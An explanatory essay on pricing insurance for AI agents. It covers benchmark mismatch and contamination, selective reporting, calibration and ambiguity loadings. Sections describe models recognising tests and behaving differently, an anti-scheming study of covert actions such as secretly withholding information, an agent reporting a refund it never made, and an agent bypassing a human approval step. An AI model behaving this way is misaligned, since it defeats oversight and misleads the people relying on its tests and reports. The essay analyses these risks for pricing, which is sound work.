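Learning the average size of an AI agent's claims could take five years or more, and few businesses will keep the same agent that long. Testing can take only days, but even with a large and accurately graded test, an insurer can misprice a policy if the agent behaves differently with real customers. The credibility calculation combined all such differences into one number, d, the typical gap between an agent's failure rate in tests and its claim frequency in use. The gap has several causes, which need different remedies.

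### Test tasks that differ from real ones

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objects that benchmarks use fixed questions, while a deployed agent has to handle anything its users type. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) quotes the broker's view that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Models also already score near the maximum on several benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Neither benchmark tests tasks such as issuing refunds, and scores this high barely distinguish one applicant from another.

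Even when test questions are realistic, the failure rate depends on which ones the testers choose. In 2026 a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested how seven AI services answered questions about the midterm elections, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Across all the election questions, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error. The two figures define an error slightly differently, but the services still did worse on voting rules than on election questions overall.

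Language mattered too. The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 14 percent of voting questions in English and 32 percent of the same questions in Spanish. Wrong answers about voting rarely lead to insurance claims, but a retailer's agent could have a similar weakness. If testers used only English and 40 percent of customers wrote in Spanish, these rates would give

0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 32% = 21%

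of questions without an answer, one and a half times the tested rate. The insurer can make this correction only if the testers tried both languages.

Testers also have to measure outcomes that matter to an insurer, such as how often a model's answers are wrong. Anthropic tested its models on the midterms with more than 600 prompts, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on such questions 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. The nonprofit found that about one in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated. The tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of Claude, but both results could be right even for the same version, because a model can search the web and still give an outdated answer.

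### Benchmark contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then repeat that material, so its score becomes a poor guide to its performance on new tasks.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs that models had memorized SWE-bench, a test that asks them to fix real bugs in public software projects. The researchers gave models only the description of each bug, without the project's code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time for projects in SWE-bench, but at most 53 percent of the time for other projects. The models may instead know famous projects better, but their SWE-bench scores would then mislead an insurer just as much if the applicant's own code is private.

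Contamination can also make a test rank models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, two models each fail 2 percent of the questions they have already seen.

| Model | Share of benchmark already seen | Failure rate on new tasks | Failure rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 6.8% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 5.0% |

An insurer that relied on the benchmark would charge less for model B, although it fails more often on new tasks.

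Gallagher Re also argues that developers who train their models to do well on the same few benchmarks end up with models that behave alike. Global Reinsurance quotes the broker's Ed Pocock as saying this "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems". If so, an underwriter would have fewer real differences between models to reflect in premiums.

New, private tasks avoid most of the problem, and a retailer can build them from its own unpublished records. But if its engineers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, those tasks also become training material, so the insurer should hold some back.

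### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

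A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an insurer only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

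Suppose the retailer's agent correctly classifies 80 percent of test tasks as tests. It fails 1 in 10,000 of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5 in 10,000 of the others. The measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per 10,000. If the agent never classifies a real customer's task as a test, the failure rate in use is 5 per 10,000, almost three times as high.

The effect is probably small for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that misreads a delivery date is likely to misread it in both testing and use. It could be larger when the agent can do the right thing but sometimes doesn't, such as when it reports a refund it never made. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by replaying real customer conversations, as OpenAI did in its simulated deployment.

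### Applicants who report only their best results

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and developers could withhold the scores they didn't like.

A business applying for insurance could do the same. Suppose it tests 27 versions of its agent on 10,000 tasks each, and every version has a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000. Any one version has only a 1.8 percent chance of finishing without a failure. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

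1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁷ ≈ 39%

If the business submits only the test with no failures in 10,000 tasks, the insurer will apply the rule of three and conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The full set of results would contain about 108 failures in 270,000 tasks, which gives the correct rate of 4 in 10,000. An insurer can protect itself by choosing the tester, or by requiring applicants to register each test before running it and submit every result.

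### A tested system that differs from the deployed one

Anthropic disputed the election test results on other grounds. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the company said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

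An insurer would want separate test results for each interface. If Claude were wrong in a third of its answers through the developer interface and a sixth of its answers on the web, testers would need about 105 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A similar dispute in 2024 gives Anthropic's objection some support. Journalists had tested several models through developer interfaces, and companies told them that the consumer versions had better election safeguards. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Claude and GPT-4 had both given inaccurate answers through the developer interfaces about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas. When the journalists then tried the consumer chatbots, both correctly explained that Texas bans clothing that promotes a candidate near a polling place. The comparison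 is imperfect because the consumer version of ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5.

The retest also found a safeguard that wasn't working. Anthropic had announced that Claude would direct voters to a trusted website, but it didn't do so for any of the six questions, and a spokesperson blamed bugs for the delay. An insurer that gave a discount for the announced safeguard would have done so before it was in use.

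Many business agents should be tested through the developer interface. A retailer that builds its own agent usually connects to the model through this interface, so the agent may not have the consumer chatbot's safeguards. Test results from the chatbot could therefore make the agent look safer than it is. Testers should use the retailer's own connection, with the same instructions, filters and permissions that will apply to its customers' requests.

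### Models that outsiders cannot test

Sometimes an insurer can't arrange any test of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to its Mythos model, because the model was reportedly skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pocock puts models restricted in this way in a fourth category, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. Rosanes quotes him as concluding that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

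Pocock's objection is overstated as a general rule. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers without testing Waymo's software, because the cars had a loss history. The objection is much more convincing for a new AI agent, which has no claims history to use in place of the missing tests. AISI tested Mythos, but its findings concerned cyberattacks and don't show how often the model would make an expensive mistake in ordinary office work.

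The gap may also be short-lived. Risk & Insurance reports that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on AISI's cyber tests. A vetted partner seeking insurance could also open its own deployment to the insurer's testers, if its contract with Anthropic allows that. Gallagher Re warns that insurers may otherwise rely on a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

### How to show that scores predict claims

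An insurer can learn how much all these problems matter by comparing test scores with later claims. Before each policy starts, it tests the agent by a fixed method and records the claim frequency it predicts from the result. It then counts tasks and claims during the policy year, and allows time for late claims.

The insurer has to cover some agents with poor scores to learn whether such agents produce more claims. If a business fixes its agent because of a poor score, the agent may then have few claims, making an accurate test look wrong. The insurer should therefore test the agent again after the repairs and use the new score.

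The comparison has to check both ranking and calibration. Ranking is good if agents with worse scores have more claims. Calibration is good if the number of claims matches the prediction at every score level. In this invented example, the insurer divides its policyholders into three groups that each handle a million tasks.

| Test score | Predicted claims | Actual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best third | 50 | 90 |
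| Middle third | 100 | 110 |
| Worst third | 200 | 150 |
| Total | 350 | 350 |

The test ranked the groups correctly and predicted the right total, but it exaggerated the differences between groups. For each additional predicted claim, actual claims rose by only 0.4. Actuaries call this number the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1.

The insurer collected enough pure premium overall, but it charged the best third 44 percent too little and the worst third 33 percent too much. If the overcharged businesses leave, the premiums from the other two groups will cover 150 claims, but the insurer will have to pay 200.

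The insurer can correct the next year's prices by weighting the test's prediction by 0.4 and the average of 117 claims per million tasks by 0.6. For the best third, this gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 117 = 90 claims per million tasks, which matches the observed rate. The calibration slope therefore works like a credibility weight for the test, but the insurer has measured it instead of assuming it.

With 350 independent claims, the 95 percent range for the slope is about 0.2 to 0.6. With only 35, it would be about −0.2 to 1.0, so the insurer couldn't tell whether the test was useless or perfect.

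Morris recommends the same check for credibility models in commercial motor insurance. A slope well below 1 means the model gives too much weight to differences between policyholders, and a slope well above 1 means it gives too little. Morris suggests investigating when the slope clearly differs from 1 in more than one consecutive cycle. For annual policies, that takes at least two years, during which most AI agents will change several times. The insurer can still learn from the comparison if it keeps the same testing method, because the comparison checks that method and can include different agents each year.

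### What cyber insurers learned

Gallagher Re has made this kind of comparison for cyber insurance. Captive International's *Gallagher Re unveils new cyber white paper* (2023) reports that the broker combined past claims with scans that look for weaknesses in a company's systems from the outside. The broker found that some scan data could predict claims. Without the claims, an underwriter could not have known which scan data to use.

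Marsh McLennan reached a similar result for security controls in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), which compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have a cyber incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, made a clear difference only when companies used it for all important access. These are associations, and companies that harden their systems may also be more careful in other ways.

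Most cyber insurers make little use of such evidence, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff. They write that insurers rely on long questionnaires and mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lack it.

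The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a human approval step prevents 60 percent of claims when it works, but the agent can bypass it in 30 percent of the businesses that report having one. The step then prevents only 42 percent of claims across all these businesses. An insurer that gave them all the full discount would have priced for 40 percent of the original claims but would pay for 58 percent, which is 45 percent more than it expected.

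Even insurers' claims records often can't show which safeguards worked. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that lawyers overseeing an investigation may not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the other side could use it in court. Competition adds to the problem, since brokers and customers prefer insurers that ask for less.

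Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave the same way. Premiums based on revenue and industry may keep an insurer solvent, but they give a business no financial reason to make its agent safer. An insurer can survive mispricing individual customers as long as its total premiums cover its claims and its customers stay, so it may see little reason to pay for better tests.

The cost of testing supports part of this argument. Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance. Many insurers could share that result because it describes the model, whereas a test of one retailer's agent is useful only for that retailer. If the retailer's test cost the same, it would add about 2.5 percent to a pure premium of $200,000 but about 50 percent to one of $10,000.

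Schwarcz and Wolff are less doubtful about some kinds of AI. They accept that insurers may be able to model crashes by driverless cars, and that a few insurers have long guaranteed the performance of AI in narrow uses. A refund agent is similar to both in that it repeats similar tasks that its owner can count. It is also easier to test than a company's whole network, where an assessor must first find all the hardware and software. Trout and colleagues compare performance evaluations to the penetration tests used in cybersecurity, in which hired experts try to break in. But cyber insurers could have required such tests for years and mostly chose questionnaires. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful about insurers, but it also says that outside checks could become "box-ticking exercises".

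### How evidence ages

An insurer that covers a company for several years will collect claims from several versions of the company's AI agent. If the insurer counts them all equally, it assumes that claims from the oldest version predict next year's claims as well as those from the current one. But discarding all earlier claims at each update would waste useful evidence, because the company's customers, refund rules and staff may stay the same.

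Actuaries deal with gradual change by giving older years less weight. Morris's model multiplies a year's weight by a fixed factor for each year of age, and estimates the factor from the data. In commercial motor insurance it was about 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for mid-sized ones and 0.13 for large ones. The half-life, the time in which evidence loses half its weight, is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(factor)

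This gives a best half-life of about 1.4 years for small companies, 4 years for mid-sized ones and 4 months for large ones. Large companies probably gain little from old data because one recent year already contains plenty of claims. The best half-life therefore depends on both how noisy the recent record is and how fast the risk changes. A single AI agent usually has few claims, which gives its insurer a reason to keep old evidence, but the agent also changes quickly, which makes that evidence less relevant.

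Suppose the retailer's agent has handled 50,000 tasks in each of the last four half-years, and the insurer chooses a half-life of six months.

| Period | Tasks | Claims | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest six months | 50,000 | 3 | 1 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 6 to 12 months ago | 50,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| 12 to 18 months ago | 50,000 | 6 | 0.25 | 12,500 | 1.5 |
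| 18 to 24 months ago | 50,000 | 10 | 0.125 | 6,250 | 1.25 |
| Total | 200,000 | 24 | | 93,750 | 8.25 |

The weighted frequency is 8.25 ÷ 93,750, or 0.88 claims per 10,000 tasks, compared with 1.2 if every period counts equally. For 100,000 tasks next year at $2,000 a claim, the pure premium is $17,600 instead of $24,000. It would be $14,400 with a three-month half-life and $20,400 with a one-year half-life.

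The fall from 10 claims to 3 may not reflect lower risk. If the two half-years were equally risky, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9 percent of the time. With a short half-life, the insurer could cut its price because of a lucky six months.

Claims reported late make this worse, because the newest period has the most weight and the least complete record. If customers have so far reported only 3 of 5 claims from the latest six months, adding the missing two raises the estimated frequency by 24 percent, to 1.09. With equal weights, they would raise it by only 8 percent.

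Ageing also limits how much loss history an agent can build up. At 50,000 tasks per half-year, the weighted total can't exceed 50,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 100,000 tasks, however long the retailer stays with the insurer.

A half-life reduces the weight of old evidence gradually, but an agent may stay the same for months and then get a new model overnight. The insurer could instead reduce the weight at each update, slightly for a reworded greeting and heavily for a new model. If it kept 30 percent of the weight after a change of model, the 93,750 weighted tasks would count as about 28,000. With the tests counted as 10,000 real tasks, the credibility weight of the retailer's claims would fall from 0.90 to 0.74. No published claims data show what percentage to keep for AI agents, and even for driverless cars the effect of a new software version is uncertain.

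Evidence can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Attackers are also getting faster. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Evidence about claims caused by attackers therefore probably needs a shorter half-life than evidence about claims caused by the agent's own mistakes.

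### What a retest can restore

An insurer can respond to an update only if it knows one has happened. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search answers changed from written summaries to lists of links around 2 February 2026, during the study. The 216 Google answers the researchers had collected the previous autumn no longer matched what voters would see. A model provider could make a similar change to the model behind a retailer's agent without the retailer noticing.

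The retailer could watch for such changes by running the same 200 difficult tasks every day. If the agent normally fails 1 percent of them, it will fail about two a day. An alarm set at seven failures in a day would go off by mistake once or twice a year, and would have about an 87 percent chance of catching a jump in the failure rate to 5 percent on the first day. But 200 tasks a day are far too few to detect a rare failure rising from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

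After an update, testers can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their failure rates. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 100,000 tasks and the new one fails 10. The insurer could then take the claim frequency in the agent's record, 0.88 per 10,000 tasks, and halve it to 0.44. As in a comparison between two agents, if the test exaggerates both failure rates by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change.

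The halving is uncertain. If the two counts are independent, the 95 percent range for the ratio of the failure rates is about 0.23 to 1.07, which includes 1, meaning no improvement. With a million tasks for each version and the same failure rates, the range would be about 0.39 to 0.64.

Retesting an updated model can't restore everything the insurer knew about the old version. Comparing the two versions' failure rates assumes that the same share of failures will become claims, but the new model may write more convincing wrong answers that fewer customers question. The old tasks also won't reveal new kinds of failure, so the retest should include some new tasks.

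Businesses may also give a better agent more power, which a test of its failure rate won't detect. Trout and colleagues argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe as a result. If an update halves the retailer's claim frequency and the retailer then lets the agent approve much larger refunds, the average claim could triple. The pure premium would then rise by 50 percent despite the better test results.

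## The extra premium charged for ambiguity

An insurer can test an agent, retest it after each update and count the insurance claims it causes, and still be left with several plausible claim frequencies. Insurers usually charge more for this uncertainty. For the retailer's agent, the extra charge could be nearly as large as the expected loss of $200,000 a year.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people choose the urn with the known mix when offered $100 for drawing a red ball, and they choose it again when offered $100 for a black one.

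No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify avoiding that urn for both bets. Someone who avoids it when betting on red because they think it has fewer than 50 red balls must also think it has more than 50 black ones, so they should choose it when betting on black. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

Standard economic theory gives insurers little reason to charge extra for ambiguity. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10 percent, another puts it at 30 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. Hogarth and Kunreuther show in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992) that an insurer that maximises expected utility would price a single policy exactly as if the chance were known to be 20 percent. Ambiguity matters slightly more with two such policies, because the chance of two losses is 4 percent if the probability is known to be 20 percent,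 but 5 percent (the average of 1 and 9 percent) if it could be either 10 or 30 percent.

### What actuaries and underwriters charge

Hogarth and Kunreuther asked North American actuaries to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair, and 469 replied. All were given the same best estimate of the chance of a breakdown, but some read that experts agreed on it, while others read that experts disagreed and that the estimate deserved little confidence. The survey also varied whether computers broke down independently or would all fail together because of a manufacturing flaw.

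The table gives the average ratio of expected loss to price. A ratio of 0.5 means that the actuary charged twice the expected loss.

| Breakdowns | Probability known | Probability ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All together | 0.60 | 0.36 |

At these averages, ambiguity raised the price by about half for independent breakdowns and by two-thirds when all the computers would fail together. The six actuaries who refused to insure at all had all received an ambiguous version.

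The extra premium for ambiguity is largest for rare losses. In earlier experiments reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) found that aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely, and that people pricing as firms were more averse than people pricing as consumers. An insurer might therefore add little to the premium for an AI agent's frequent small mistakes, but a lot for the chance that the agent wipes a customer's database.

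Underwriters and reinsurers respond in much the same way. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report a survey that drew 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 insurance companies. One scenario involved an underground chemical tank with a 1 percent chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average premiums, before expenses and profit, were:

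| Chance of a leak | Cost of a leak known | Cost of a leak uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Ambiguous | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Doubt about the probability added 54 percent to the premium when the cost was known and 32 percent when it wasn't. In a separate survey of reinsurers, ambiguity raised the price of insuring against a defective product by about 70 percent, but only 9 percent of those contacted gave usable answers.

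Testing firms may all give an underwriter of AI agents the same wide estimate, or they may give precise estimates that contradict each other. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) compared these two cases by asking 80 US insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to price cover for homes that would each suffer $100,000 of damage in a flood, hurricane or fire.

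| Yearly chance of damage, from two modelling firms | Average premium per home | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | |
| Both say between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | 25% |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | 30% |

Overall, premiums did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two ambiguous cases. For fire, premiums were 8 percent lower when estimates conflicted than when they were imprecise. For floods and hurricanes, premiums were higher when estimates conflicted, but those differences could have been due to chance.

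Most of the 25 to 30 percent increase may reflect a higher expected loss rather than ambiguity aversion. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer that averaged the two figures would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000. Measured against those expected losses, the loading was 28 percent with a known probability, 28 percent with an imprecise one and 33 percent with conflicting ones. Cabantous and colleagues checked their results against the ordinary average, but they mistakenly used $1,125 instead of $1,250, which made the loading for ambiguity look larger. The older surveys are better evidence because they gave every respondent the same best estimate.

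### Formulas for an ambiguity loading

Suppose the insurer's best estimate of the yearly loss from the retailer's agent is $200,000, but the expected loss would be $800,000 under the worst assumptions the insurer considers plausible. Economists have proposed several ways to make a decision from such a range.

The most cautious is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989. Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility*, apply it to people buying insurance. The decision maker has a set C of plausible probability distributions and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst:

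V(Z) = minimum, over every distribution μ in C, of the expected value of u(Z) under μ

Here Z is the decision maker's final wealth and u is the utility of that wealth. For an insurer that cares only about expected profit, the worst distribution is the one with the highest expected loss, so it would charge at least $800,000, which is four times the best estimate and more than most retailers would pay.

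A milder rule gives the worst case only part of the weight:

Premium = (1 − w) × best estimate + w × worst case

Ellsberg himself suggested a rule of this form. With 30 percent weight on the worst case, the premium before expenses is

0.7 × $200,000 + 0.3 × $800,000 = $380,000

If better evidence lowers the worst case to $400,000 and leaves the best estimate unchanged, the premium falls to $260,000. The evidence is therefore worth $120,000 a year, which is w times the fall in the worst case. A related rule, α-maxmin, combines the worst case with the most favourable case rather than with the best estimate.

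Neither maxmin nor the weighted mix takes account of how likely the worst case is. Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, does. In the notation of Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, the decision maker calculates expected utility under each plausible distribution π, applies a function φ to the result, and averages over the distributions according to their likelihood ν:

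V = E_ν [ φ( E_π [u] ) ]

If φ is a straight line, ambiguity makes no difference. If it curves so that bad distributions count for more, the decision maker is averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 6 in 7 chance that the expected loss is $100,000 and a 1 in 7 chance that it is $800,000. The average is $200,000. One simple choice of φ squares each expected loss, so that $800,000 counts as 64 times as bad as $100,000 instead of eight times. The equivalent known loss is then

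√[(6 × 100,000² + 800,000²) ÷ 7] ≈ $316,000

If there were a 1 in 3 chance of a worst-case loss of $400,000, and the loss were otherwise $100,000, the average would still be $200,000, but the equivalent known loss would be $245,000.

| Rule | Premium with a worst case of $800,000 | Premium with a worst case of $400,000 | Yearly value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
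| Smooth, with squared losses | $316,000 | $245,000 | $71,000 |
| 30% weight on the worst case | $380,000 | $260,000 | $120,000 |
| Maxmin | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The premium depends as much on the rule as on the evidence, and these formulas do not determine which weight or φ an insurer should choose.

### How ambiguity raises the cost of capital

Dietz and Walker (2019), in *Ambiguity and Insurance*, give the loading a financial basis. An insurer needs enough capital to survive a very bad year. The EU's Solvency II rules, for example, limit the chance of ruin to 0.5 percent a year, so an insurer has to be able to pay a loss that it expects only once in 200 years. Its investors want a return on that capital, and policyholders pay for it:

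Premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital that the policy requires

In this model, the insurer averages its plausible estimates to get the expected loss, so ambiguity doesn't change that part of the premium. But the insurer may be unwilling to rely on an average when its survival is at stake. In the earlier version by Walker and Dietz, the insurer holds enough capital to meet the limit even under the worst plausible estimate.

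Suppose the retailer's policy is the insurer's only one, investors want a 10 percent annual return, and a 1-in-200-year loss is three times the expected loss. If the insurer knew the expected loss was $200,000, it would hold $600,000 at a cost of $60,000 a year and charge a premium of $260,000. If $200,000 were only its best estimate and the expected loss could be as high as $800,000, it would hold $2.4 million at a cost of $240,000 a year and charge $440,000.

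Ambiguity adds $180,000, the same amount as the 30 percent weight did. The two match because the weight equals the cost of capital times the ratio of the extreme loss to the expected loss, 0.10 × 3 = 0.3. An insurer could therefore calculate its weight instead of guessing it. If its investors wanted only a 5 percent return, the weight would be 15 percent. A large insurer might also need less extra capital for this policy, because its other policies are unlikely to have their worst year at the same time.

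The 2019 version lets the insurer choose how cautious to be by putting a weight of α on the worst case and 1 − α on the most favourable one. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, applied it to about 5 million homes in Florida, using 15 models with different estimates of how often hurricanes would strike. With α at 0.5, the premium was $11.3 billion, of which $3.8 billion was expected loss. With α at 1, it was $13.6 billion, 20 percent more. For 3,000 homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica, where the uncertainty was about how well the buildings would withstand wind, the same change in α raised the premium by 43 percent.

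### Which evidence lowers the loading

Dietz and Niehörster also removed each of the 15 Florida models in turn. The premium barely changed unless they removed the most or least pessimistic one. Another estimate in the middle of the range therefore does little to reduce an ambiguity loading. It still helps in estimating the expected loss, which came out much too high when they used only the two extreme models.

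An insurer should ask why its worst case is so bad before it pays for more tests. Suppose the retailer's $800,000 worst case reflects two separate doubts, that claims could be twice as frequent as the best estimate and that they could be twice as large. Resolving either doubt would lower the worst case to $400,000 and save $120,000 a year under the 30 percent rule, but running another million simulated tasks might not resolve either one.

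| Evidence | Likely effect on the worst case |
|---|---|
| More simulated tasks of the same kind | Almost none once the sample is large |
| Another public benchmark score | Almost none, because it doesn't test the retailer's system |
| A red-team search that finds nothing | Small, because a better attacker may succeed |
| Human checks of the automated grader | Lowers it if grading errors were a large part of the doubt |
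| Claims from other agents that took the same test | Lowers it if test scores turn out to predict claims well |
| A refund limit that the agent can't change | Lowers it directly by capping the size of those claims |

The evidence is worth the full $120,000 only if it turns out well. If a study has a 50 percent chance of lowering the worst case and otherwise changes nothing, it is worth $60,000 on average. The study might also raise the best estimate. If the best estimate rose to $300,000 while the worst case fell to $400,000, the premium would be $330,000, a saving of only $50,000. Any saving also lasts only until an update makes the evidence out of date.

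Owners of underground tanks had a similar opportunity. According to Kunreuther and colleagues, testing a tank cost about $1,000, while cleaning up a leak could cost more than $1 million. They recommended that insurers require inspections, because an inspection shows the condition of that particular tank.

### Whether the loading is a bias

Some evidence suggests that insurers charge extra for ambiguity out of habit. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey, 70 actuaries wrote down how they had reached their price. Most began with the expected loss, and 15 then multiplied it by a factor for the risk. One charged only the expected loss when the probability was known and added 25 percent when it was ambiguous. This actuary's notes did not include a reason for choosing 25 percent.

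A fixed percentage can easily be wrong. Dietz and Niehörster calculated how much an insurer that averaged the probabilities from its hurricane models would have to add to match the premium with α at 0.5. It would have to add at least 15 percent in Florida and 30 percent in Dominica, so adding 25 percent would have been more than enough in Florida but too little in Dominica.

Several parties may also charge for the same ambiguity. An underwriter may not know that the price an actuary recommends already includes a margin for ambiguity, and may add another. A reinsurer may then add its own. If each of the three adds 25 percent to the previous figure, a $200,000 expected loss leads to a price of about $391,000. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters should state their adjustments so that the company can remove duplicates.

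Managers also have personal reasons for caution, because an insolvency can ruin their careers, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. A high loading could therefore be sensible for the manager who sets it but a mistake for the company's owners. Walker and Dietz leave open whether it is rational for a company to plan for the worst case.

Capital costs are the best argument that the loading is sound. Some actuaries in the survey complained that the scenarios didn't specify how much the company could afford to lose, which suggests they were considering more than the expected loss. *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a model in which raising capital is expensive and competing insurers guard against errors in their probability estimates. Ambiguity generally raises their prices,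 but prices fall when the industry has plenty of capital. They can even fall below the expected loss if investments tend to do well in years when claims are high. The same evidence about an AI agent could therefore lead to a higher premium after a bad year for insurers.

Competition gives insurers another reason to add a margin. Suppose five insurers estimate the retailer's yearly loss at $100,000, $150,000, $200,000, $250,000 and $300,000, and the true figure is $200,000. The estimates are right on average, but if each insurer charges what it estimated, the retailer will buy from the cheapest insurer, which will lose an average of $100,000 a year. Economists call this the winner's curse. The more the estimates vary, the larger the margin an insurer needs to avoid it.

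Markets could correct an excessive loading over time, because an insurer that charges too much will lose customers to one that charges less. Hogarth and Kunreuther expect ambiguity to matter less where people make the same decision repeatedly and soon see the result. If the retailer's expected loss of $200,000 comes from 100 claims of $2,000, the insurer will know within about a year whether the true number is closer to 100 or 400. If it comes from a 1 in 20 chance of a single $4 million loss, the insurer would learn very little from several years without a claim.

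A sensible loading can also look like a bias after a long quiet period. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, many insurers based their prices on the previous two decades, which averaged 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year, compared with 2.2 for the whole period since 1944. A number of insurers failed after the storm.

On balance, some loading is justified, but it should depend on the insurer's capital and on how bad the plausible losses are. An insurer that adds the same percentage whatever evidence the retailer provides is probably acting out of habit, and the retailer then has no reason to pay for better evidence.

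### When cover becomes too expensive

If expenses and profit take 30 percent of the final premium, the retailer would pay $543,000 with a worst case of $800,000 and $371,000 with a worst case of $400,000. A retailer willing to pay up to $400,000 would buy insurance only if better evidence supported the lower worst case.

Buyers may accept a high loading if they are uncertain too. In numerical examples, Birghila and colleagues found that a buyer who considered a wider range of probabilities was willing to pay more for insurance. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe a television manufacturer that promised customers free sets if Belgium won the 1986 football World Cup. The manufacturer paid about $30,000 to insure against a $300,000 loss, although bookmakers' odds of 25 to 1 implied an expected loss of about $11,500.

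A high loading for ambiguity can lead to adverse selection, because businesses whose own records show few losses are less likely to pay it. Such businesses should share their logs with the insurer, since doing so could lower their premiums.

An insurer can also reduce its uncertainty by capping the cover. If the policy pays at most $500,000 a year in total, that is the insurer's worst case, and the premium under the 30 percent rule is at most $290,000 before expenses. The retailer would bear any losses above the $500,000 cap.

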